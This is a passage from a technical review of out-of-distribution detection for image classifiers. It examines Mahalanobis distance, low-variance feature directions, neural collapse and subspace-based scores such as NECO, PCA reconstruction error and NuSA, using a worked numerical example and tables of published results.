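| A $(0.5, 2, 0)$ | 12.25 | 1 | 0 | 13.25 | 16.25 |
| B $(4, 0, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| C $(9, 0, 0)$ | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| D $(4, 0, 0.1)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Threshold | | | | 7.81 | 16.6 |

For a Gaussian class, the squared Mahalanobis distance from a member to the class mean is a sum of three squared standard normal variables. It therefore follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, and 95% of members fall below 7.81. With that threshold, Mahalanobis distance flags A, B and C and accepts D. Euclidean distance flags only C. It narrowly accepts A and places B closer to the mean than most training inputs.

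Since $\lambda_i$ is the average squared deviation of the training features from their class means along $u_i$, dividing by it makes each term average exactly 1 over the training set when the distance is to an input's own class mean. Low-variance directions therefore do not dominate the scores of familiar inputs. The directions differ only in how they respond to deviations that do not follow the training variances. For example, if some unfamiliar inputs had ordinary features plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in every direction, the noise would add 0.02 to the average term along $z_2$, 0.09 along $z_1$ and 9 along $z_3$.

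Detection is harder in high dimensions than the three-dimensional example suggests. With 512 Gaussian features, the squared distance of an ID input averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32, and the 95% threshold is about 566. An input that is ordinary in 511 directions must typically deviate by more than seven standard deviations in the remaining one to exceed that threshold. B's ten standard deviations would usually be enough, but C's five and A's three and a half would not. In a real network, the score depends largely on moderate deviations that add up over many directions.

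### The generative-classifier justification

Lee and colleagues justify the score through a connection with generative classifiers, which model how the features of each class are distributed and then derive class probabilities from Bayes' rule. Suppose class $c$ has prior probability $\beta_c$ and Gaussian features with mean $\mu_c$ and the shared covariance $\Sigma_W$. Bayes' rule then gives a softmax classifier with

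$$w_c = \Sigma_W^{-1}\mu_c, \qquad b_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\mu_c + \log\beta_c .$$

They inferred from this that the features of an ordinary softmax classifier might also follow Gaussian distributions with a shared covariance. As evidence, they assigned test images to the class with the closest mean in Mahalanobis distance. For a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, this was about as accurate as the network's softmax layer.

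The derivation does not work in reverse, since many other feature distributions also lead to softmax probabilities. In the numerical example, the class probabilities would be the same for any distribution of $z_3$, as long as $z_3$ had the same distribution in both classes and was independent of the other features.

The accuracy comparison has a related weakness. Expanding the squared distance gives

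$$(z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}(z-\mu_k) = z^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}z - 2\mu_k^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}z + \mu_k^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}\mu_k .$$

The term $z^\top\Sigma_W^{-1}z$ is the same for every class, so it cancels when the classifier compares classes but remains in the detector's score. B's squared distances to the two class means are 100 and 164, while a point exactly at the first mean has distances of 0 and 64. The difference is 64 in both cases, so the generative classifier is equally confident about the two points, and only the detector distinguishes them. High classification accuracy is evidence that the differences between distances are right, but it provides little evidence about the part of the score that flags B.

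Lee and colleagues also describe the score as measuring the log of a probability density, which is more accurate than calling it a classifier's confidence. For Gaussian classes, the density is low wherever the features are far from every class mean, even if one class is much more probable than the others.

The basic Mahalanobis score was good but not the best available in 2018. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN house numbers as OOD data, its AUROC was 93.92%, compared with 89.88% for maximum softmax probability. ODIN, which adjusts the softmax score with temperature scaling and a small change to the input image, reached 96.65%. At the usual threshold, the basic Mahalanobis score accepted 45.5% of the house numbers, compared with 13.5% for ODIN.

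The detector owes much of its reputation to two additions: changing the input slightly to reduce its Mahalanobis distance before scoring it, and combining distances from several layers. Together they raised AUROC to 99.14%, but Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so the detector had seen examples of the OOD data. When they tuned it on adversarial images (images altered to fool the classifier) instead, AUROC was 95.5%. The basic score, without these additions, is therefore a better measure of what the geometry of the final features contributes.

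### Kamoi and Kobayashi's challenge

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, argue that the classes of a softmax classifier are unlikely to share a covariance. The final layer takes inner products of features and weights, so each class's features tend to stretch outward from the origin in their own direction. Ellipses with the same orientation cannot fit them all. The paper illustrates this mismatch with a network with two final features, trained on handwritten digits.

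They therefore needed another explanation for the score's success. They hypothesized that, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a few directions hold most of the variance and the information needed for classification, while the remaining directions help detect unfamiliar inputs. In an initial check that supported this, they subtracted the nearest class mean from the features of a CIFAR-10 ResNet and found that SVHN images varied more than CIFAR-10 images even along eigenvectors with little training variance.

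To test the idea, they defined two variants of the score. The partial Mahalanobis distance sums only the terms for a chosen set $S$ of eigenvectors:

$$\Delta_S^2 = \sum_{i\in S}\frac{\big(u_i\cdot(z-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_i} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the closest class mean in the class-conditional version. In the numerical example, a partial distance over $z_3$ alone flags B and accepts the other three inputs. A partial distance over $z_1$ and $z_2$ flags A and C and accepts B and D.

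The marginal Mahalanobis distance ignores class labels. It fits a single Gaussian to all training features, with the overall mean $\mu$ and the total covariance $\Sigma_T$:

$$M_0(z) = (z-\mu)^\top\Sigma_T^{-1}(z-\mu) .$$

This gives scores of 1.01 for A, 100.94 for B, 4.76 for C and 1.94 for D. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is 7.05, so only B is flagged. A scores lower than D, even though it lies between the classes, because the single Gaussian is centred on the gap between them.

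### Which components classify and which detect

Kamoi and Kobayashi's main experiment used the 512 final features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as OOD data. They sorted the principal components (the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix) from largest to smallest variance and split them after the ninth. For the classification test, they trained a logistic regression on each group of components.

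| Components | Classification accuracy | Detection AUROC, class-conditional | Detection AUROC, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 94.1% | 93.92% | 93.92% |
| 1–9 | 94.1% | 88.09% | not reported |
| 10–512 | 20.5% | 94.05% | 93.94% |

Euclidean distance from the mean reached an AUROC of 89.33%, close to the result for components 1–9. This is expected, since Euclidean distance depends mostly on high-variance directions.

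Components 10–512 detect SVHN as well as the full set does, yet their accuracy in classifying CIFAR-10 images is only about twice the 10% expected from guessing. Information that barely helps tell the classes apart was therefore enough for detection. The first nine components also detect SVHN well above chance, at 88.09%, but removing them did not make detection worse.

However, the classification and class-conditional columns describe different components. Kamoi and Kobayashi did not subtract class means in the classification test, so its components are eigenvectors of the total covariance, while the class-conditional distances use the within-class covariance. In the numerical example, the first component is $z_1$ for the total covariance but $z_2$ for the within-class covariance, and only $z_1$ helps to classify. The figures of 94.1% and 88.09% therefore do not measure classification and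 detection with the same nine directions.

Kamoi and Kobayashi note that the marginal distance uses the same components as the classification test. The results for components 10–512, 20.5% accuracy and 93.94% AUROC, therefore best support their hypothesis. The experiment has no marginal result for components 1–9, so it does not show how well out-of-distribution inputs could be detected using only the directions useful for classification.

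Cutting after component 9 is a natural choice for the total covariance, although Kamoi and Kobayashi call it arbitrary, because ten class means can differ in at most nine independent directions. If the classes are tight and well separated, those directions will also have the most total variance, so the first nine components will contain nearly everything needed for classification. This argument does not apply to the within-class covariance.

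The cut also makes "low-variance" a loose description of the second group. The first nine components account for about 70% of the variance, so the other 503 account for about 30%, and the tenth may have fairly high variance. We cannot tell from this experiment whether the useful directions are near the twentieth component or the five-hundredth.

### Why the number of directions matters

The second group also has the advantage of being larger. For Gaussian ID features, a partial distance over $m$ components has a mean of $m$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2m}$. If OOD inputs raise the average of every term by $\varepsilon$, the average total rises by $m\varepsilon$, or $\varepsilon\sqrt{m/2}$ standard deviations. This is $2.1\varepsilon$ for nine components and $15.9\varepsilon$ for 503. The larger group could therefore detect OOD inputs better even if none of its directions were more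 informative than the first nine. Comparing groups of equal size from different parts of the spectrum would remove this advantage.

Size also helps to explain why the marginal distance matches the class-conditional one. Eigenvectors are only one way to split a Mahalanobis distance into terms. As *AP-OOD* (2026) shows, any linearly independent vectors $v_j$ that satisfy $\sum_j v_j v_j^\top = \Sigma^{-1}$ give the same total. It is possible to choose vectors that split both distances at once, so that each $v_j\cdot z$ has a within-class variance of 1 and a between-class variance of $\gamma_j$, with no correlation between different $j$. The squared distance $M_k$ to the mean of class $k$ and the marginal distance $M_0$ are then

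$$M_k(z) = \sum_j \big(v_j\cdot(z-\mu_k)\big)^2, \qquad M_0(z) = \sum_j \frac{\big(v_j\cdot(z-\mu)\big)^2}{1+\gamma_j} .$$

With ten classes, $\gamma_j$ is zero for at least 503 of the 512 vectors. Along those vectors, every class mean equals the overall mean, so the two distances have identical terms. Relative Mahalanobis distance, a later variant, subtracts one distance from the other, which cancels these terms. In the numerical example, only the term for $z_1$ differs between the two distances.

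Algebra thus partly explains why the marginal distance also reaches 93.92%. This result does show that the nine terms that can differ had little effect on how well the score separated SVHN from CIFAR-10. But A and C show that those terms can determine the outcome when an input departs from the training data in a direction that separates the classes.

### How far the finding extends

Kamoi and Kobayashi also compared the marginal and class-conditional distances on 18 combinations of network, training set and OOD set, using ResNet and DenseNet (another convolutional network). The two distances' AUROCs never differed by more than 0.8 points. Both distances used the changed inputs and the combination of layers, which were tuned on the OOD set being tested. Most AUROCs were above 97%, which left little room for a difference.

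Tuning the detectors on one OOD set and testing them on another produced larger differences. For a CIFAR-100 ResNet with detectors tuned on SVHN, the AUROC on LSUN scenes was 43.4% for the class-conditional version and 76.7% for the marginal one. For a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the class-conditional version did better, with 98.4% against 93.0%. Both versions combine many layers, so these results reveal little about the final features, but they show that the two distances are not interchangeable.

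The comparison between directions 1–9 and 10–512 used one architecture and mainly one pair of datasets. SVHN, which contains house numbers, is far-OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, so the result may not carry over to unfamiliar animals or vehicles. Lee and colleagues also tested their CIFAR classifiers mainly on house numbers, scenes and Tiny ImageNet.

Kamoi and Kobayashi themselves found exceptions when they changed how the network learns. They trained small convolutional networks on the handwritten characters of Omniglot and used the letters and digits of EMNIST as OOD data. For an ordinary classifier, the marginal Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 80.65% and Euclidean distance 47.48%. Euclidean distance did better for Prototypical Networks, which learn to classify by distance to class averages (84.71% against 80.34%), and for Matching Networks, which compare inputs with individual examples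 (by 15 points). On photographs of birds, with other ImageNet categories as OOD data, Mahalanobis distance did better for all three kinds of network, though no AUROC exceeded 68%. They conclude that low-variance directions are not always informative and that the effect may depend on the architecture and the datasets.

These results date from 2020 and come from small images. *MaRS* reports a similar pattern for medical images. With MIDOG as ID data and FNAC2019 as OOD data, the OOD inputs stood out mainly in the lowest-variance directions of the residual subspace. Janiak and colleagues studied a wider range of vision models and found that low-variance directions dominate detection in only some of them.

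## Where do low-variance directions come from, and do unfamiliar inputs move along them?

Kamoi and Kobayashi could detect house numbers from 503 feature directions that contributed little to classification. Such directions exist because separating the classes takes far fewer directions than the classifier has features. They have small variance in the training data, but they help a detector only if unfamiliar inputs move along them.

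### How training concentrates variance

The means of $C$ classes, measured from the overall mean and weighted by class size, sum to zero. Any one of them is therefore determined by the others, so they span at most $C-1$ dimensions, and the between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ has at most $C-1$ nonzero eigenvalues. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 512 features has at least 503 orthogonal directions in which the class means do not differ and all variance is within-class. When there are more classes than features, as with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the limit does not guarantee any such directions.

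Training also reduces the spread within each class. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the features is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z} = \sum_{c \neq y} p_c\,(w_c - w_y) .$$

Gradient descent changes the network so that the features move towards $w_y$ and away from the weight vectors of competing classes. This push continues after the classifier gets every training image right, because $p_c$ never reaches zero. It is much stronger near the boundary. In the numerical example, it is about 800 times as strong at $z_1 = 0.5$ as at the class mean. Features near the boundary therefore tend to move closer to the rest of their class.

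Every term in the sum is a difference between weight vectors, so the loss pushes features only within a subspace of at most $C-1$ dimensions and never along the classifier's null space. Something else must reduce the variance there, likely weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most training includes. If the penalty applied to the features themselves, minimising the total would remove any null-space component, because doing so would lower the penalty without changing the loss. In practice, the penalty applies to the weights of all the layers, so null-space variance need not vanish.

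### Neural collapse, property by property

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse, a pattern that deep classifiers approach when training continues after the training error reaches zero. Ben Ammar and colleagues list its four properties, usually abbreviated NC1 to NC4.

NC1 is the collapse of variability: features converge on their class means, and the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ approaches zero. The usual measure is

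$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big) ,$$

where $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues of $\Sigma_B$ and leaves the others at zero. In the numerical example, the measure is $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{16} \approx 0.03$. It would be the same if the variance along $z_2$ were 400 instead of 4, because the class means do not differ along $z_2$. A value near zero is therefore weak evidence that features vary little in the remaining directions.

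NC2 concerns the class means. Measured from the overall mean, they approach the same length $m$, and every pair forms the same angle $\theta$. For classes of equal size, these centred means sum to zero, which fixes the angle:

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_c (\mu_c-\mu)\Big\|^2 = C m^2 + C(C-1)\,m^2\cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta = -\frac{1}{C-1} .$$

Ten classes thus end up about 96 degrees apart. The name for this arrangement is a simplex equiangular tight frame.

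Under NC3, the classifier's weight vectors line up with the centred class means, so its null space consists of the directions in which the class means do not differ. Under NC4, the classifier increasingly assigns inputs to the class whose mean is nearest in Euclidean distance.

Because the class means are arranged symmetrically, $\Sigma_B$ has $C-1$ equal eigenvalues of $m^2/(C-1)$, and the rest are zero. As $\Sigma_W$ vanishes, the eigenvalues of the total covariance approach these values. For CIFAR-10 and 512 features, this gives nine eigenvalues of $m^2/9$ and 503 close to zero. Kamoi and Kobayashi's network was still far from this limit, with about 30% of its variance outside the first nine components.

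Neural collapse constrains the shape of $\Sigma_W$ much less than its size. The matrix can shrink towards zero while its largest eigenvalue stays ten times or a million times its smallest. The ranking of inputs by Mahalanobis distance depends on the shape of $\Sigma_W$ but not its size, because multiplying the matrix by a constant rescales every distance by the same factor.

### Two claims about the remaining directions

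Low feature rank and neural collapse support the claim that ID features vary little outside the few directions that separate the classes. Detecting OOD inputs along the low-variance directions also requires OOD features to vary more there, which does not follow from this claim.

A feature that is zero for every image the network could receive has zero variance on all inputs, so it can't help detect unfamiliar ones. A network may also ignore some property of images, for instance because its training images all came from a single visual domain.

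Low variance can instead come from a correlation that holds for the training images but not for others. Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99. Their covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 1.99 along their sum and 0.01 along their difference. If an unfamiliar image has one feature 1 above its mean and the other at its mean, it is 0.71 from the mean along the difference. That is seven standard deviations in that direction, although neither feature is more than one standard deviation from its own mean.

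*GEODE* (Abrahao, 2026) provides evidence that correlations create most of the low-variance directions in at least one network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Abrahao made artificial outliers by shuffling each of the 512 features independently among the images in a batch, so that each feature kept its variance but lost its correlations with the others. The average length of the component outside the subspace of the ID features rose from 0.96 to 5.55. Shuffling would have changed little if that part of feature space had consisted of individual features that barely vary.

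### Where OOD features lie

The same experiment included real OOD images and mixtures of features from two classes. The table lists distances from the overall mean, which average about 5.1 for ID features.

| Features | Distance from the overall mean, relative to ID | Cosine with the closest class mean | Length outside the ID subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID training images | 1.00 | 0.958 | 0.96 |
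| Near-OOD images | 0.84 | 0.719 | 1.24 |
| Far-OOD images | 0.76 | 0.699 | 1.37 |
| Shuffled ID features | 1.10 | 0.096 | 5.55 |
| Mixtures of two classes | 0.86 | 0.906 | 0.84 |

Both kinds of OOD image extend farther outside the ID subspace than the training images do, which supports the second claim. So does Kamoi and Kobayashi's observation that SVHN images varied more than CIFAR-10 images along low-variance eigenvectors. But the ID row describes images the network was trained on. New ID images may also extend farther outside the subspace than training images do, so the true difference between OOD and ID images is probably smaller than the table shows.

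OOD features also remain mostly inside the ID subspace. About a tenth of their squared distance from the overall mean lies outside it, compared with 4% for the training images. They change more within the subspace, where they are closer to the centre and less aligned with any class. A typical OOD image for this network is mostly like A in the numerical example, and a little like B. Its features are very different from the shuffled ones, so most of the correlations among features must hold for unfamiliar images too.

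### Are OOD features orthogonal to the class means?

In 2023, Ben Ammar and colleagues proposed a fifth property of neural collapse, NC5, which became the basis of their detection score NECO. As training proceeds, they argued, the mean of the OOD features becomes orthogonal to the ID class means. They measured the average absolute cosine between them:

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\left|\frac{\mu_c\cdot\mu_{\text{OOD}}}{\|\mu_c\|\,\|\mu_{\text{OOD}}\|}\right| .$$

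They trained a ResNet-18 for 350 epochs and a ViT-B for 6,000 steps on CIFAR-10, saved the networks at regular intervals, and used CIFAR-100 and SVHN as OOD data. The measure fell towards zero for both architectures.

This result is about the mean of a whole OOD dataset and, as Ben Ammar and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't carry over to single inputs. Suppose, in the numerical example, that half of the OOD inputs have features $(4, 1, 0)$ and the other half $(-4, 1, 0)$. Their mean is $(0, 1, 0)$, which is orthogonal to both class means. Yet each input lies half a standard deviation from a class mean, and no score in the example would flag it. The average cosine of 0.7 between Abrahao's OOD images and their closest class means is therefore compatible with NC5.

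Cosine similarity also doesn't measure length, so OOD features could become orthogonal to the class means by losing their component along those means, without gaining anything in other directions. In a plot of a ViT's first two principal components, Ben Ammar and colleagues found ImageNet-O, texture and house-number images gathered near the origin, while the CIFAR-10 classes formed separate clusters. This is evidence that the OOD features lost their class component, but the plot doesn't show what happens in the other several hundred directions.

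A more direct test of the second claim scores each input by the length of its features outside the principal subspace. Ben Ammar and colleagues included this residual score among their baselines, with very different results for two architectures:

| ID data | OOD data | ViT, AUROC | ResNet-18, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 98.49% | 76.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.95% | 90.21% |
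| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 94.63% | 45.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 92.43% | 72.52% |

For the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 images on the whole extended slightly less far outside the principal subspace than ID test images did, so the second claim fails for this pair. Maximum softmax probability could still detect the CIFAR-10 images, reaching 75.35%. The ViT was pre-trained on the much larger ImageNet-21K, so the difference between the columns may reflect training data as much as architecture.

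Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) give a plausible reason in *BootOOD* why near-OOD images are the hard case. Images similar to the training classes may produce features between the directions of those classes, so requiring orthogonality would be too strict. Their training method mainly makes artificial OOD features shorter than ID features, but also penalises their cosine similarity with the classifier's weight vectors. The mixtures in Abrahao's experiment show the effect of pure interpolation. They extend even less outside the ID subspace than the training images do, so they would look familiar under a residual score. Real near-OOD images were less aligned with a single class than these mixtures and extended farther outside the subspace.

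### When OOD features enter the null space

Training could push OOD features into unused directions if they do not move there by themselves. PFS (Wu et al., 2025) trains on auxiliary outlier images and pushes their features into the classifier's null space. Abrahao reimplemented it for CIFAR-10 and obtained a near-OOD AUROC of 93.75% with maximum softmax probability. Nearest-neighbour distance, the distance from an input's features to those of its nearest training images, reached only 14.38% on CIFAR-10 and 19.84% on CIFAR-100.

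Abrahao explains the failure with a theorem. Suppose all ID features lie in the span of the weight vectors and have length $r_{\text{ID}}$, while all OOD features lie in the null space and have length $r_{\text{OOD}}$. The two subspaces are perpendicular, so the distance between any ID feature and any OOD feature is

$$\sqrt{r_{\text{ID}}^2 + r_{\text{OOD}}^2} .$$

An OOD feature is then equally far from every class, and Abrahao argues that nearest-neighbour detection needs variation between those distances.

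But a constant distance still allows detection if it is large. With fully collapsed classes, an ID test feature would lie very close to its neighbours, while every OOD feature would be at least $r_{\text{ID}}$ away from the training data. Nearest-neighbour distance would then separate the two perfectly. Abrahao notes that failure also depends on how tightly the ID classes cluster, and this condition matters more than the theorem.

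The trained network also violated the theorem's first assumption. The classifier did not use the null space, but the ID features did. Abrahao reports each group's average feature length and the share of its squared length in the span of the weights. Multiplying the length by the square root of each share gives the approximate length in each subspace:

| Training | ID, in the span of the weights | ID, in the null space | OOD, in the span of the weights | OOD, in the null space | Nearest-neighbour AUROC |
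|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.31 | 3.30 | 4.79 | 3.49 | 90.64% |
| PFS | 3.51 | 2.83 | 0.96 | 3.42 | 14.38% |
| GEODE | 5.63 | 1.40 | 4.88 | 1.34 | 91.11% |

Under PFS, 39.3% of the squared length of ID features lay in the null space, and their average length there was not much below that of OOD features. Having a null-space component therefore did not by itself distinguish an input from the training data. For a distance-based score, a direction is unused only if the training features do not extend or vary along it, regardless of the weights.

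This explains why the null space did not guarantee detection, but not why the AUROC was 14.38%, far below chance. In about 86% of ID–OOD pairs, the OOD input must have been closer to its neighbours in the training set than the ID input was to its own. The averages in the table do not readily explain this, because an ID and an OOD feature with those lengths must be at least about 2.6 apart. A few unusual training images with features near those of the OOD inputs would be enough, since the score uses only the nearest neighbours. This is a guess, and the result comes from a single reimplementation.

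It is clearer why PFS succeeded with softmax probabilities. The length of OOD features in the span of the weights fell from 4.79 to 0.96, which brought their logits close together. Like A, these features moved towards the decision boundaries. Logit-based scores detected this loss of length but were unaffected by any length the features gained in the null space.

GEODE, Abrahao's own training method, penalises the length of shuffled features but allows them more length when they point towards a class mean. In the variant in the table, OOD features had no more length in the null space than ID features, but nearest-neighbour detection was as good as with ordinary training. Nearest-neighbour detection evidently did not need extra movement into the null space to perform this well.

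The lengths in this table are measured from the origin, so they include the overall mean, which all inputs share. In the ordinary network, ID features have a length of 3.30 in the null space but extend only 0.96 outside the ID subspace when measured from the overall mean. Most of the null-space length is therefore probably a common offset rather than variance.

### Does more collapse help detection?

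Earlier evidence suggested that collapse helps OOD detection. Ben Ammar and colleagues cite work by Haas, Yolland and Rabus in which more collapsed networks detected OOD inputs better, and in which L2 normalisation (dividing each feature vector by its length) made networks collapse sooner. But normalisation also removes variation in length, so collapse may not explain all of the improvement.

Longer training slightly improved OOD detection in Abrahao's experiments. Between 100 and 400 epochs on CIFAR-100, near-OOD AUROC rose from 80.25% to 81.69% for maximum softmax probability and from 80.30% to 81.31% for nearest-neighbour distance. Abrahao attributes the gains to neural collapse, but longer training also changes much else about a network. Another table in the paper lists the 100-epoch nearest-neighbour result as 77.75% instead of 80.30%, and this discrepancy is larger than the gain from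 longer training.

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports the opposite effect for CenterLoss, which adds a penalty on the squared distance between each feature vector and a learned centre for its class. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without the penalty. The penalty raised the ratio of between-class to within-class distance from 2.5 to 7.5 and accuracy from 93.11% to 93.40%, but lowered detection on all three OOD sets:

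| OOD data | AUROC with CenterLoss | AUROC without |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 91.63% | 93.72% |
| 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | 89.55% | 90.79% |
| Random noise | 99.80% | 100.00% |
| Average | 93.66% | 94.83% |

This comparison used one random seed. Five runs with CenterLoss had a standard deviation of 0.85 points, and the best of them averaged 94.48%. The single run without the penalty beat all five, which is suggestive, but the 1.17-point difference could be partly due to chance.

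The experiment also does not isolate Mahalanobis distance. Ray's detector feeds that distance, the cosine with the closest class mean and the entropy of the softmax probabilities into a small network. The network was trained on house numbers and random noise, two of the three kinds of OOD data in the test, although the test images were new. Mahalanobis distance alone, on Ray's ordinary classifier, averaged only 67.90%.

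Even a perfectly isolated result for one score may not hold for another. Suppose that further training in the numerical example halves every ID deviation from its class mean but leaves the class means and OOD inputs unchanged. The threshold for squared Euclidean distance falls from 16.6 to about 4.2, so A, at 16.25, is now flagged. The OOD inputs' squared Mahalanobis distances quadruple, but the threshold remains 7.81, and the score flags the same three inputs as before. If OOD deviations also halved, neither score would rank any input differently.

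Euclidean distance improves most when training reduces variance along the widest directions. If the variances along $z_1$ and $z_2$ fell to 0.01, to match $z_3$, Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance would rank inputs identically, and Euclidean distance would flag B for the first time. Mahalanobis distance improves less because it already divides out the large variances.

Collapse can also hurt Mahalanobis distance more than Euclidean distance. Suppose training draws all inputs towards $z_3 = 0$, so that the ID standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.05 while B moves from 1 to 0.1. B goes from ten standard deviations out to two, and Mahalanobis distance now accepts it. Euclidean distance already accepted B before the collapse. The effect of collapse on a variance-weighted score therefore depends on whether OOD deviations shrink faster or slower than ID deviations in the same directions.

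Ray did not measure this and offers two other hypotheses. One is that CenterLoss squeezes the space between classes, so OOD inputs there lie closer to a class mean. This is hard to reconcile with his finding that the space between classes tripled relative to the spread within them. The other is that the covariance matrix of very compact features becomes ill-conditioned, with eigenvalues that differ so widely that its inverse is unreliable. Ray adds $10^{-5}$ to every eigenvalue to prevent this. If variances fall below that value, the added constant largely determines the weights, and the directions with the least variance lose some of the extra influence that Mahalanobis distance would give them. Ray's feature vectors have 512 dimensions and unit length. A total within-class variance of 0.005 would average about $10^{-5}$ per direction, so this effect is possible in his network.

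## Which other scores measure movement in low-variance directions?

Mahalanobis distance weights every feature direction by the inverse of its training variance. Several simpler scores divide feature space into two subspaces, ignore one, and measure the unweighted length of a feature vector's component in the other. This avoids inverting a covariance matrix, but the result depends heavily on the choice of subspaces. In the numerical example, these scores detect B only if the measured subspace contains $z_3$ and excludes $z_2$, because training features vary too much along $z_2$ for B's displacement to stand out.

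### Reconstruction error

Principal component analysis (PCA) supplies the most common division. Let $U_k$ contain the $k$ eigenvectors of the total covariance with the largest eigenvalues, and let $M = U_kU_k^\top$ be the projection onto their span. Projecting a centred feature vector and adding the mean back gives a reconstruction, and the reconstruction error is the length of what the projection loses:

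$$e(z) = \|(I-M)(z-\mu)\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i>k}\big(u_i\cdot(z-\mu)\big)^2} .$$

A high value indicates an unfamiliar input. The sum is a partial Mahalanobis distance over the residual subspace, without the division by $\lambda_i$. Higher-variance directions within that subspace therefore contribute more to the sum than lower-variance ones.

| Input | Error with two components kept | Error with one component kept |
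|---|---|---|
| A $(0.5, 2, 0)$ | 0 | 2 |
| B $(4, 0, 1)$ | 1 | 1 |
| C $(9, 0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| D $(4, 0, 0.1)$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Root-mean-square for ID inputs | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Threshold | 0.20 | 3.92 |

B's error is 1 in both columns. With two components kept, this is ten times the typical ID error. With one component kept, the residual subspace includes $z_2$, so about 62% of ID inputs have a larger error than B, and B is classified as ID.

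In 2023, Guan, Liu and colleagues, in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the error barely separated ImageNet images from four OOD datasets. They used a ResNet-50 and kept 256 of its 2,048 directions. To explain the failure, they split the error into two factors:

$$e(z) = \|z-\mu\|\,\sin\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the centred feature vector and the principal subspace. OOD features tended to have larger angles, as the method needs, but they also tended to lie closer to the mean. The two effects largely cancelled.

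Guan and colleagues support the difference in length with a calculation that increases the OOD variances to account for skewed activations. This adjustment is unnecessary because the ordinary sample variance is unbiased for skewed data too. Their direct measurements of $\|z-\mu\|$ are better evidence, and show that OOD features are shorter on all four datasets.

Dividing by $\|z-\mu\|$ would leave $\sin\theta$ alone. Guan and colleagues instead divide by the uncentred length, which earlier work had found to be larger for ID inputs:

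$$r(z) = \frac{e(z)}{\|z\|} .$$

They describe the separation from this regularised error as still weak, so they combine it with the energy score:

$$F(z) = \big(1-r(z)\big)\,\log\sum_c e^{\ell_c} ,$$

where a low value indicates an unfamiliar input. On the ResNet-50, this raised energy's average AUROC from 86.17% to 88.81%, and most of the gain came from textures.

Multiplying by $1-r$ limits how much the residual can change the combined score $F$. With two components kept, B has $r = 0.24$, far above the ID threshold of about 0.05, so the regularised error flags it. But multiplication only reduces B's logarithm term from 4.0 to 3.0, which is still above the threshold for $F$ of about 2.3, so $F$ accepts B while flagging A. B's ten standard deviations along $z_3$ are only a quarter of its length, and $F$ responds to that share, not the number of standard deviations.

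### NECO and the share of length in the principal subspace

NECO measures the part of the feature vector that reconstruction error discards. Ben Ammar and colleagues divide the length of its projection onto the first $k$ principal components by its full length:

$$\text{NECO}(z) = \frac{\|Mz\|}{\|z\|} .$$

A low value indicates an OOD input. The reasoning is that under neural collapse, the first principal components contain the class means, while OOD features become orthogonal to them. The projection onto these components should therefore be close to zero for OOD inputs and clearly nonzero for ID inputs.

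If the training mean is at the origin, Pythagoras' theorem gives $\text{NECO}^2 + r^2 = 1$, so NECO and the regularised error rank all inputs identically. The rankings can differ when the mean is not at the origin, because only the regularised error subtracts the mean before projecting.

In the example, B's NECO is 0.970 whether the principal subspace has one dimension or two. With two dimensions, nearly all ID inputs have values very close to 1, so the threshold is about 0.999 and NECO flags B. With one dimension, ordinary variation along $z_2$ lowers the threshold to 0.66, so NECO accepts B. A's value is 1 with two dimensions and 0.24 with one, so NECO accepts A in the first case and flags it in the second.

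Scaling a feature vector up or down does not change the ratio. The ratio therefore avoids the cancellation that Guan and colleagues found in the plain error when features shrink towards the origin, but it also cannot detect C, whose features are a scaled-up class mean.

*GradPCA* (2025) applies the principal-subspace idea to gradients of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. At the final layer, this is closely related to applying it to features, because the gradient of logit $\ell_c$ with respect to $w_c$ is the feature vector $z$. Gradients for earlier layers contain information that $z$ lacks.

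### NuSA and the null space of the classifier

NuSA (null space analysis) takes its subspace from the weights instead of the training features. With $P_W = W^\dagger W$, the projection onto the span of the weight vectors, Cook and colleagues compute

$$\text{NuSA}(z) = \frac{\|P_W z\|}{\|z\|} .$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the feature vector and that span. A low value means much of the vector's length lies in the null space.

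In this example, the null space is the plane of $z_2$ and $z_3$, and NuSA equals $|z_1|/\|z\|$, which is also the fDBD score. NuSA flags A but accepts B, even though B's entire deviation lies in the null space. B's null-space component has length 1, while ID inputs have a root-mean-square length of 2 there. The one-component residual fails in the same way.

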